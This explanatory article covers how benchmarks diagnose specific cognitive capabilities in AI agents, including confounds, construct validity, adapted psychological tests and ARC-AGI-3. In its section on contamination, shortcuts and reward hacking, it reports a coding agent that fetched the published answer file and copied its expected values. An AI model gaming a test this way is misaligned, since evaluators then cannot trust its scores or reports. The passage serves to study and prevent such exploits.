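# Benchmarks of Specific Cognitive Capabilities in AI Agents, and How They Resist Gaming

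## What does a diagnostic benchmark of an agent measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks yield a success rate, the share of tasks a system completes. For a diagnostic benchmark, designers choose tasks so that the pattern of successes and failures shows which capabilities a system has or lacks, such as remembering where an object went or planning several steps ahead. Some diagnostic benchmarks focus on a single broad ability. ARC-AGI-3, for example, focuses on learning in an unfamiliar environment.

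Many of the systems tested are agents. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adjust how they act. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, such as a simulated room, a video game or a folder of computer code. Some agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Others consist of a large language model and a harness, the software that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps records between steps.

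The harness can supply an ability the model lacks. A bare language model's only working memory is its context window, the text it can take in at once. A harness can add a file of notes, and a memory test then measures the model and the notes together. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case from the cooperative card game Hanabi, where extra reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. A score therefore describes a particular combination of model and harness, and a claim about the model alone needs further evidence.

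### One failure, several causes

Suppose an agent in a simulated room with three screens sees a ball roll behind one of them and earns a reward for fetching the ball. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) discusses a task much like this one, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual laboratory with a version that uses cups.

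An agent that fails to retrieve a ball hidden behind one of three screens may not have distinguished the ball from the floor. It may have seen the ball but lacked object permanence, the understanding that hidden things continue to exist. It may have forgotten which screen to look behind. Or it may have seen and remembered correctly but failed to plan a route around the obstacles, or planned one and then steered off a ramp. The agent scores zero in every case, so a 40% success rate over a hundred trials could result from any of these causes. Success is ambiguous too, because an agent that picks a screen at random will choose correctly about a third of the time.

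Different trials would help, but more of the same kind would not help much. If the agent reaches the ball over the same ramps when no screen hides it, its vision and steering are probably fine. Burden and colleagues argue that if the agent also does well on other tasks that require memory, a problem with object permanence is the likely cause of the failure.

A confound is anything other than the target capability that changes the score, so what counts as a confound depends on which capability the benchmark is claimed to measure. The ramp is a confound if the task is meant to measure object permanence. If the same task is used to study steering, the ramp is the test and the screen is a confound.

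### What a total score hides

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, make the general case against relying on overall scores. Their best-known example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men only 0.8% of the time. The same program would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces, because an overall score depends on the mix of test items as well as on the system.

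What a benchmark measures also depends on how its tasks are weighted. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, includes one on understanding sports and others on causal reasoning. A simple average gives each task equal weight, which few people would choose if they had to defend the choice.

An agent's overall success rate doesn't show why it fails. Suppose two agents each fetch a ball in half of the trials. The first fails whenever the ball stays hidden for more than ten seconds, and the second fails whenever there is a ramp in the way. They have the same success rate but need different repairs, and only the second is a sensible choice for a building with level floors and long delays.

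Breaking results down has drawbacks, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to label every test item with the features that might matter. Each slice also contains less data than the whole, so an apparent weakness may be due to chance, and the more slices a researcher inspects, the more of these false weaknesses will appear. A total score is still useful for comparing systems quickly, but it doesn't reliably show what will happen in a new situation or what needs fixing.

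### Capability and performance

Performance is what an agent does on a given occasion, while a capability is an ability that explains its behaviour across many occasions. Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction between performance and "competence", which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. An agent can perform well without the relevant capability, or have the capability and perform badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of one student who cheats and passes without the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge but fails from anxiety. According to the paper, researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first kind of case.

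According to the summary in *Just aware enough* (2026), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed in 2024 that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The reliability requirement rules out lucky guesses, and the definition also rules out coincidental success, as when a system has memorised the answer. A system that fails for an irrelevant reason can still have the capability, because the definition only requires success under appropriate conditions.

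Deciding which reasons are irrelevant is often the hard part. Language models have had trouble adding large numbers, and Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, attribute much of the trouble to tokenization, which splits text into chunks before the model processes it. A common number such as 100 may be a single chunk, while a long number is split in awkward places. Performance improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem. Tokenization is therefore a confound if the claim is about arithmetic, but it is part of what the test should measure if the claim is about whether an accountant can paste raw figures into the system and trust the sum.

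Capabilities also come in degrees. Burden and colleagues treat performance as the result of how a task's demands compare with the system's capabilities. If a task requires an agent to remember *n* hidden objects and the agent can hold *m*, then to a first approximation it succeeds when *m* ≥ *n* and fails otherwise. Noise and biases, such as a preference for turning left, blur this boundary. A series of tasks with rising *n* can locate *m* more precisely than a single task, which shows only whether *m* lies above or below one value of *n*.

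### Construct validity

Nobody can observe memory, planning or reasoning directly, so a test of any of these abilities needs an argument that the score reflects it. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that it arises whenever a test is meant to measure a quality that is not "operationally defined". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies that phrase to AI benchmarks.

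*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. Its 29 expert reviewers read papers on 445 language model benchmarks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they aimed to measure, but close to half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Confounds were common. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for a model. GSM8K, a well-regarded set of school mathematics problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. The reviewers accept it as a test of school mathematics but are more doubtful that it tests logical reasoning in general.

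A capability label on a group of tasks is, by itself, weak evidence of what the tasks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models and finds that the rankings agree about as strongly across labels as within them. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" were separate abilities and the labels were accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. The abilities may still be separate, because developers may improve many of them at once, which would also make the rankings agree. To measure them separately, designers need tasks that distinguish them.

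### Origins in the study of animals and infants

Psychologists who work with animals and small children faced this problem first, since their subjects cannot explain what they are doing. In a University of Cambridge blog post, Voudouris retells the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes's account of a cat that would spring at a door handle, press the latch with a paw and push against the doorpost with her hind legs. She may have understood the mechanism, imitated people, as Romanes suggested, or learned by trial and error. Testing her on a slightly different door would help distinguish these explanations, because a cat that understands latches should manage it, while one that has learned a single sequence of movements probably will not.

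Other subjects know more than they show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't understand gravity. When experimenters had infants watch staged scenes instead of grasping objects, the infants stared longer at an object that floated without support, as though it had surprised them.

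A classic test of object permanence in dogs closely resembles the example of the ball behind the screen. The experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a barrier, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work found that the container had distracted them, and tests with other designs now suggest that dogs do have the ability, as Voudouris and colleagues recount.

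Removing the obstacle does not always reveal a hidden ability. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language to test whether only the shape of the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from talking. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as better evidence of a real difference between chimpanzees and humans than a failure to speak would have been, because the experiment had ruled out the most obvious other explanation.

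### The Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning

Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind brought a similar approach to artificial agents in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares its experiments to unit tests in software engineering, which each check one part of a program. By its criteria, a good experiment targets one issue, removes confounds, challenges current agents, runs quickly and can be made gradually harder. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023), which used the suite, lists 468 tasks, with results in seven categories that include memory and exploration.

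The memory test removes almost everything except the need to remember. At the first step, the agent sees a cue that is −1 or +1 with equal probability. For the remaining steps it sees only a zero and a clock. At step *N*, the last step, it must choose −1 or +1, and it earns a reward if its choice matches the cue. The agent doesn't have to recognise anything or move around, so most of the explanations that complicate the ball-and-screen task don't apply. The researchers ran agents at lengths from *N* = 1 to *N* = 100, with 10,000 attempts at each length, and measured how far the agents fell short of the best possible reward.

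Of the three learning algorithms compared, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN used networks that carry nothing over from one step to the next, and neither learned anything beyond length 1. The third, A2C, used a recurrent network, which does carry information forward. It performed well up to *N* = 30 and was essentially guessing after that, because the training procedure passed learning signals back through only 30 steps. Neither a single pass mark nor an average over all the lengths would have shown this sharp drop.

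On the suite's exploration test, the ranking changed. An agent descends a grid of *N* rows, moving left or right at each step. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that moves right every time receives the large reward at the end. Random moves succeed with probability 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, about one in a thousand for 10 rows and one in a quadrillion for 50. Only Bootstrapped DQN, an agent built for exploration but without working memory, coped with large grids. The agent with the best memory explored badly. Averaging the two tests would have hidden these differences, which a developer needs to know about. Osband and colleagues intended the suite for this kind of diagnosis. A developer who spends days improving an agent's exploration but sees no gain on a large task can use it to check quickly whether exploration was the bottleneck.

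Such tight control also narrows what the result shows. The memory test checks whether an agent can remember one binary cue while nothing else happens, so an agent that passes might still lose track of several balls behind several screens. Burden and colleagues also criticise sorting tasks into categories and reporting a score for each, because the conclusions then depend heavily on who did the sorting.

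### Contamination, shortcuts and reward hacking

Even a well-designed task can give a misleading score, and three of the ways in which this happens need separate names.

Contamination is exposure to the test's tasks, or to close copies of them, before the test. GSM8K has been public for years, and models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. An agent that had trained in the same rooms used for the ball-and-screen test could have learned which screen to visit in each room, and would not have needed to watch the ball.

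A shortcut is a way to succeed at a task without using the capability the task is meant to test. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unintentional cues. Burnell and colleagues describe a modern example, an image classifier that excelled at labelling ships and horses by relying on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the picture's source. In the room with the screens, an agent might head for the last place where the ball was visible. It would often find the ball, whether or not it understood that the ball still existed.

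Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or its surroundings instead of doing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that fetched the published version of the file it was supposed to write, then produced a file with the same structure and expected values. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases with a flawed reward from cases with a flawed environment, though it describes the border as fuzzy. The reward would be flawed if the ball-and-screen test gave a point for every touch of the correct screen, because an agent could collect points by bumping into it repeatedly. The environment would be flawed if a bug in the simulation let objects pass through each other, because an agent could then walk through the walls.

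The coding agent's trick resembles contamination, since in both cases the system has access to the answer. But contamination happens before the test, often unintentionally, and may leave no trace in the agent's behaviour, whereas fetching a file is an action during the test and appears in the log. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, relies on such evidence. Reviewers count an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. They count it even if the system blocked the attempt or the agent later reversed it.

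## How are psychological tests adapted for AI agents?

Benchmark designers need tasks that draw on the capability they want to measure, and many borrow those tasks from psychology. Psychologists have spent about a century building tests of memory, planning and reasoning for children, patients and laboratory animals. For many of these tests, they know how people or animals usually score.

Adapting a psychological test for an AI agent requires choices that the test's inventors didn't have to make. In a memory test, a language model can reread everything in its context window, while a child can't look back at an earlier page. A model also needs a prompt, even for a maze task that a rat would start without instructions. The designer must also decide whether the model sees a picture or reads a description, and whose scores to compare with the model's. Each choice can change which ability the test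 measures.

### Tasks with one dominant ability

*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents KidGym, a benchmark that draws on the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests. KidGym consists of small picture-based games for multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The games cover five abilities: execution (carrying out a simple instruction), memory, learning, planning and "perception reasoning" (drawing conclusions from a picture).

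Some parts of the Wechsler scales don't transfer directly to AI models. The scales score processing speed, but a model's response time depends heavily on its size and hardware, so KidGym instead measures how accurately a model follows simple instructions. Wechsler tasks in which a child handles blocks or points to parts of the body also have no direct equivalent.

No task requires only one ability, so KidGym tries to make one dominate and keep the demand for the others low. If a task isn't about memory, the relevant information stays on the screen. A "backpack" at the bottom shows what the agent is carrying, so the agent shouldn't fail by forgetting that it picked up a key. The agent also chooses from a list of actions such as "pick up the basketball", so it doesn't have to move to the ball step by step. Six of the 12 tasks target a single ability in this way, and the other six each combine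 two.

Maze, one of the single-ability tasks, tests planning. The agent sees a picture of a room in which locked doors block the way to a diamond. It picks an action from a lettered list, then receives a new picture and a new list. To reach the diamond, it must collect keys and use each one on the door of the same colour. The easiest level has one door and the hardest has three.

Memory Maze also requires the agent to remember a location. The agent first sees where the diamond is and chooses "continue". The diamond then disappears, several treasure chests appear, and the agent must open the chest where the diamond was. Both tasks use a new random layout in every round, so memorising a solution helps little.

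Ye and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier and some in several sizes, for 100 rounds at each level of each task. The table gives success rates for three of the strongest models at the easiest level of two tasks and their memory versions. In Filling, the agent chooses the missing piece of an animal picture. In Memory Filling, the complete picture disappears before the agent chooses.

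| | Maze | Memory Maze | Filling | Memory Filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 62% | 74% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 66% | 81% | 81% |
| o3 | 87% | 44% | 83% | 81% |
| People | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Random actions | 38% | 5% | 25% | 25% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining abilities, citing lower performance on the memory versions of Maze and Filling than on the originals. Their results support this for Maze but not for Filling, where the strongest models did about as well after the picture disappeared. Memory Maze also seems harder for reasons largely unrelated to memory. It adds a choice between several chests, and random play succeeds far less often than in Maze.

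Memory Filling probably lowered these models' scores so little because the prompt in the memory tasks includes every earlier picture, so the vanished animal is still in the model's input. Ye and colleagues recognise that models can reread the whole history, and they define a model's memory as its capacity to retain and use earlier information in context. That ability is useful, but a child who can no longer see the page needs a different one.

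KidGym also gives each model a score out of 100 for each ability. It weights a task's three levels at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, from easy to hard, and averages over all the tasks that involve the ability. GPT-5 scores 67 for memory, against 99 for people. With the same weighting, it scores almost 100 on two of the four memory tasks, one about recalling objects and one about recalling which objects go together. Its average falls because it scores 54 on Memory Filling and 16 on Memory Maze. It scores only 53 and 38 on the ordinary versions of these two tasks, which require no memory. Much of the apparent memory weakness therefore comes from difficulty with pictures or planning.

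Visual perception is another confound. One task asks the agent to collect an exact number of items from piles of one to three. People never failed at it, while the best model succeeded in 72% of rounds at the easiest level. Sharper images raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 54% to 79%, so a good part of its trouble was in telling the items apart, although Ye and colleagues conclude that models are not sensitive enough to quantity. Models also did much worse at rebuilding patterns of random blocks than at completing animals. At the easiest level, the best success rate was 30% for the blocks, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 83% for the animals.

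### Memory tests for a system that can reread

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) presents NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three tests clinicians and researchers use with people. Raven's Progressive Matrices test abstract reasoning, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly someone responds when a rule changes, and a search game tests spatial working memory, the ability to keep locations in mind while using them.

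The search game begins with eight closed boxes, one containing a token. The player opens one box at a time until they find the token. The program then hides the token again, always in a box that has not yet held it. The game ends when every box has held the token or the player has made 64 guesses. A good player remembers which boxes have already held the token and which were empty in the current search. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token.

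Luck affects how quickly a player finds a token, so the score depends on avoidable errors instead. These are opening a box that can no longer hold a token, reopening a box already found empty in the current search, and naming a box that doesn't exist. The formula is

score = (tokens found ÷ tokens required) × (1 − errors ÷ valid guesses).

OpenAI's o4-mini found every token in the hard text version, but about 15 of its 79 guesses were avoidable errors, so it scored 0.81.

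People who take the original test have to remember their moves, but the models receive a record of all their moves so far. Haznitrama and colleagues divide working memory into maintenance, which is holding information in mind, and manipulation, which is updating the information and acting on it. They argue that the test still measures manipulation, because the record replaces only maintenance.

This defence is reasonable, but the change removes most of the difficulty for people, which was remembering their moves. In the paper's own data, eleven people averaged 0.90 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so the version the models took is almost trivially easy for people. Nine of the ten models tested also got a perfect score on its easy text form.

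A record of past moves makes less difference in card sorting. The player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without knowing which of these counts, and learns only whether the match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The record doesn't include the current rule, so the player still has to work it out. People's average score rose only from 0.78 to 0.84 when they had the record.

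*WMIP* (2026) presents a test of how well a model tracks a changing situation. The paper acknowledges that, while the sequence remains visible, final answers cannot show whether the model kept a running tally or worked everything out again from the beginning at each step. A person who loses count usually can't go back over the sequence.

Models' errors also suggest that they face a different task from people. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests. One was digit span, in which the test-taker repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards. People managed three digits backwards 96% of the time but nine digits forwards only 33% of the time. The models averaged 61% and 75%, respectively. Length is the main obstacle for people, who have to remember the list. The models could see the digits, so they could copy a long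 list, but they often failed to reverse a short one. Hou and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as estimates of memory capacity.

### Pictures turned into text

A Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The test-taker works out how the figures change along the rows and columns, then picks the figure that completes the pattern. NeuroCognition includes picture matrices and a new text version, in which each cell contains a string of characters. A rule might require every string in a row to have an even number of vowels, or the strings to grow by two characters from one cell to the next.

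Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the picture and text versions both measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, because psychologists define that ability independently of the form a problem takes. But the definition doesn't establish that these particular items measure it, and scores on the two versions differed widely. People got about 81% of the picture problems right in an earlier study, while nine people who tried the multiple-choice text problems averaged 43%. GPT-5 did better on text, scoring about 54%, compared with 28% on pictures. The human figures are rough, but such large differences in opposite directions are hard to explain if both formats measure only abstract reasoning. The text problems also require counting letters, which tokenization may make harder for a model, while the picture problems require accurate vision.

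The search game gives clearer evidence, because the same model can play it in several formats. In the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also received text, even though the text added no new information about the state of the game. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle with remembering, and models with manipulating information they already have.

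Trouble reading the pictures would explain this result at least as well. The game requires the same manipulation in both formats, so a model that succeeds with text can probably do it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, scored perfectly on the easy text version but got 0.01 on the easy picture version, where about 51 of its 64 guesses named a box that didn't exist. Haznitrama and colleagues classify such errors as "grounding" failures, meaning failures of basic skills such as reading the display, and count them separately from failures of the target ability. Without that separate count, the score of 0.01 would look like a complete lack of working memory.

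Having the text was not always enough for a model to do well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.98 on the hard version with text alone but only 0.48 with text and pictures together. The pictures seem to have interfered with its use of the text.

### Finding the goal from reward

Tests designed for animals have an advantage over human tests because they don't depend on the subject understanding instructions. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) rebuilds nine classic rodent experiments as small worlds that a language model explores through text, including mazes, a box with levers, and a chamber in which the animal must move to avoid a shock. Every experiment uses the same prompt, which describes how to move but not the task. The agent has to learn what to do from rewards and penalties, such as pressing a particular lever.

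One of the nine is the radial arm maze, a standard test of working memory in which eight corridors lead out from a centre and four of them contain food. A rat does well if it collects all the food without going back to a corridor it has already emptied. In the AI version, the agent receives a map made of keyboard characters, with an arrow showing its position and direction. It replies with up to eight moves, which can be stepping forward, turning left or right, or waiting. It can also write itself a note of up to 500 characters. The program carries out the moves and sends back new maps and any reward, and the agent continues until it succeeds or uses up its 400 steps. By default, the agent can see only its last five observations and actions, so it has to use the note to keep track of anything older.

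The best open-weight model completed this maze in 10% of trials, compared with an estimated 70% for rodents. Claude Opus 4.7, using the same note-taking interface, completed it in all ten trials in its best display format. Bugaud takes this as evidence that the open-weight models' difficulty in keeping track of visited corridors is not inherent in the basic design of language models or in the interface, and attributes it to differences in scale and training.

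Across all nine experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7%, the best open-weight model 68.0%, and random moves 38.0%. The estimated average for rodents was 78.9%. The pattern reversed in the shock-avoidance task, where an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, succeeded in 95% of trials, while most of the proprietary models succeeded in only 10% to 40%. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models may be more cautious about acting early, which would slow their learning within the 50 steps allowed. If so, their low scores result from how they explore and are only weak evidence of whether they can learn to avoid a penalty.

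The agents also get instructions and advice that rats don't, so they are less like rats than the design suggests. The prompt doesn't name the task, but it includes the instruction "Your only goal is to maximize cumulative reward" and advice to repeat rewarded actions, track position and test hypotheses.

The text map changes some experiments more deeply. In the original Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. Over repeated trials, it learns the platform's location from landmarks around the room. CheeseBench shows the platform as a symbol on the map. Bugaud confirmed that a simple path-finding program searching for the symbol succeeds every time without any spatial learning. A language model still has to discover that the symbol matters, but it can then read the location off the map. Success is therefore weak evidence of the spatial memory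 that the original experiment measures.

The interface affects the scores as much as the choice of model does, so Bugaud treats the scores as results for the model and interface together. In separate runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average success ranged from 20% to 57%, depending on settings such as the number of moves per reply and the length of the visible history. The model did better when it could see only its last observation and action (57%) than when it could see the last ten (27%). Each experiment had only 15 trials, so the exact figures are unreliable.

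### Comparisons with people and rodents

The rodent average of 78.9% is an estimate, since no rodent did the tasks in the same form as the models. Bugaud derived the rodent rates from published learning curves and calls them order-of-magnitude reference points. The curves often show something other than success or failure. The water-maze study, for example, recorded the length of the animal's path, so Bugaud had to estimate how many trials would count as successes. For shock avoidance, the reference rate of 70% comes from rats on an exercise programme, while sedentary rats in the same study reached only about 53%. The animals had also been through several training sessions, whereas each model had a single run.

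Claude Opus 4.7's lead over the rodents is too small to mean much, and it depends on a generous scoring rule that counts each model's best result across three display formats in every experiment. Using only the standard top-down map lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, so Claude Opus 4.7 could land above or below the rodent average.

The comparisons with humans also have limitations. NeuroCognition's human scores for the search game and card sorting come from only 11 people. KidGym draws on a children's test, but its human players were university students aged 20 to 25, so its results don't show at what age a child would match a given model. Hou and colleagues used large sets of published human data but didn't give people the text versions of the tests, so differences between people and models could come from the change of format.

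*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) raises an objection that better data would not resolve. It argues that psychologists calibrate a test for a particular population, and that a score loses its established meaning outside that population. The paper calls it an "ontological error" to treat an AI system's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. The test may lack measurement invariance, meaning the same score may not indicate the same level of the same trait in humans and AI systems.

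A test designed for people can measure something different in AI models, as one of Hou and colleagues' tests shows. In the human version, people decide whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, then bet a small or large number of sweets on each answer. If they bet more on their correct answers, they have some awareness of what they know. Of the 54 models tested, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time and always bet low, which might suggest that it didn't know how well it was doing. Hou and colleagues then retested 51 of the models with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, so the test had mostly measured a preference for a label.

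A human-like pattern of results is also not enough to show that a model makes mistakes for the same reason people do. In the two-back test, letters appear one after another, and the test-taker reports a match when a letter is the same as the one two places earlier. People are more likely to report a false match when the letter appeared recently, but not two places earlier. Models showed the same pattern, but they also reported false matches for 33% of other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

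The designers of the three benchmarks accept part of the objection. Ye and colleagues agree that human abilities don't map one-to-one onto those of models, and they use the Wechsler scales as a guide to which abilities to test. Haznitrama and colleagues agree that their versions are not fully equivalent to the human tests but maintain that they preserve the core demands. Bugaud says CheeseBench is mainly meant to measure how well an agent discovers an unstated task, with rodents as a rough point of reference. All of these researchers still assume that a test labelled "memory" or "planning" measures something more general than success at that test.

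### Do tests of the same ability agree?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions for checking this assumption, both from Cronbach and Meehl's original account of construct validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, which is convergent validity. They should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of different abilities, which is discriminant validity. Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

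Haznitrama and colleagues paired each of their tests with an existing benchmark that they thought required the same ability. The picture version of Raven's matrices correlated strongly (0.87) with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. The other two correlations, based on ten models, were 0.43 for the search game and 0.24 for card sorting. Neither was statistically significant, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute the weak results to the paired benchmarks being less demanding. The overall NeuroCognition score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. The test as a whole therefore tracks how good a model is in general, but there is little evidence that its parts track separate abilities.

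Hou and colleagues studied many more models and compared them with people who had taken several of the same tests. Among 345 people, scores on digit span and the n-back test correlated at 0.32, as expected of two tests of working memory. Among the models, the correlation was 0.08. Random noise can't explain the difference, because the models' scores on these tests were highly consistent. The models' digit span scores correlated much more strongly with their scores on the Stroop test, in which the test-taker names a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, even though psychologists class the Stroop test as a measure of control and not of memory. That correlation was 0.44 in models and 0.06 in a different group of people.

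The researchers also checked whether the psychologists' categories helped predict a model's scores. They sorted the 13 tests into five groups, such as working memory and episodic memory, and predicted each score from the model's general level of performance. Adding the model's scores on the other tests in the same group reduced the error by about 3%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no improvement. About 15% of all the ways to divide the tests into groups of the same sizes did at least as well as the psychologists' categories. In simulated data with groups about as distinct as they are in people, 5% or fewer did at least as well in 97 of 100 runs.

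A model's general level was far more informative, and it rose with the number of parameters. This fits the earlier finding that benchmarks with different capability labels agree on model rankings about as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. Hou and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove the categories useless. The direct comparison of how strongly tests group together in people and in models was inconclusive. They tested no proprietary models, and most of their models answered without reasoning first, so the abilities of stronger systems may be organised differently.

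## How does ARC-AGI-3 test learning in an unfamiliar environment?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small computer games that measures how efficiently an agent learns to play a game it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which released it in March 2026, set up its own game studio instead of adapting existing psychological tests.

The foundation's two earlier benchmarks consist of static puzzles. François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation, introduced the first benchmark in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver has all the evidence at the start, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to gather evidence by acting, and every action counts towards its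 score.

### A game without instructions

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each turn it takes one action, and the game responds with a new grid or a short animation. A game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The game doesn't change while the agent thinks, so reacting quickly doesn't help.

Nobody tells the agent what the keys do or what counts as winning. The official prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise only explains how to reply.

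In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to copy a small pattern onto a canvas by turning a container of paint and pouring from it. A new player sees only coloured blocks and has to discover that one key turns the container and another pours, that the direction of the container decides where the paint lands, and that the pattern in the corner is the target.

The first level of each game is a tutorial that even random play may occasionally solve. Later levels add new elements and combine them with earlier ones, so an agent that has learned the game has an advantage over one that starts again at each level. The public games have 6 to 10 levels.

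The designers tried to make the games equally unfamiliar to everyone. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and goal-directed behaviour. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also compared games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

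### Four abilities and one score

ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities:

- exploration, which is acting to obtain information;
- modelling, which is turning observations into an account of how the game works;
- goal-setting, which is working out what to aim for without being told;
- planning and execution, which is finding a series of actions that reaches the goal, and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

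Completing a level usually takes all four, so a failure doesn't show which was missing, just as with the ball behind the screen.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes an agent that failed only at identifying the goal. Tycho is a harness in which a language model can write a program that simulates the game, check it against past moves and use it to plan. In a game called sk48, the agent's simulator repeatedly reproduced the observed moves exactly. But the agent had never completed a level, so it had not seen what counted as winning. It guessed at goals from pictures on the screen, such as lining up blocks in a certain order of colours, and made a long plan for each guess. After 314 actions it had completed no levels and scored zero. Only the record of its simulator and plans showed that it had largely worked out the game's mechanics.

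Better modelling doesn't necessarily raise the score either. Lehmann and colleagues compared two versions of Tycho on the 25 public games, using the same language model. In the first, the agent decided when to request a simulator, and the simulator correctly predicted 16% of test moves. In the second, the harness called for repairs whenever a prediction failed, and accuracy rose to 88%. The first version scored 88 out of 100 on the games and the second scored 83. Each version was run only once, so the five-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the more accurate simulators brought no visible benefit.

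ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why the two models fail. Coding agents compared 160 replays and reasoning records with written strategies for each game, and people checked the findings. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. ARC Prize acknowledges that total scores would not show this difference.

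The replays also show that a model can complete a level without understanding the game. In ka59, a game about moving pieces into matching outlines, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The first level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake, but the second required pushing pieces and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

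A model can also score low for reasons other than the four abilities. ARC Prize intends the games to test reasoning rather than perception, but people see a coloured picture, while the official interface gives language models a text version of the grid. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a maze game, ls20, in both forms. The model repeatedly ran into walls and failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as a table of 4,096 numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture. Banwait concludes that the main obstacle is perception, not planning. One trial on one level is too little to support such a general claim, but it shows that the format can matter a great deal.

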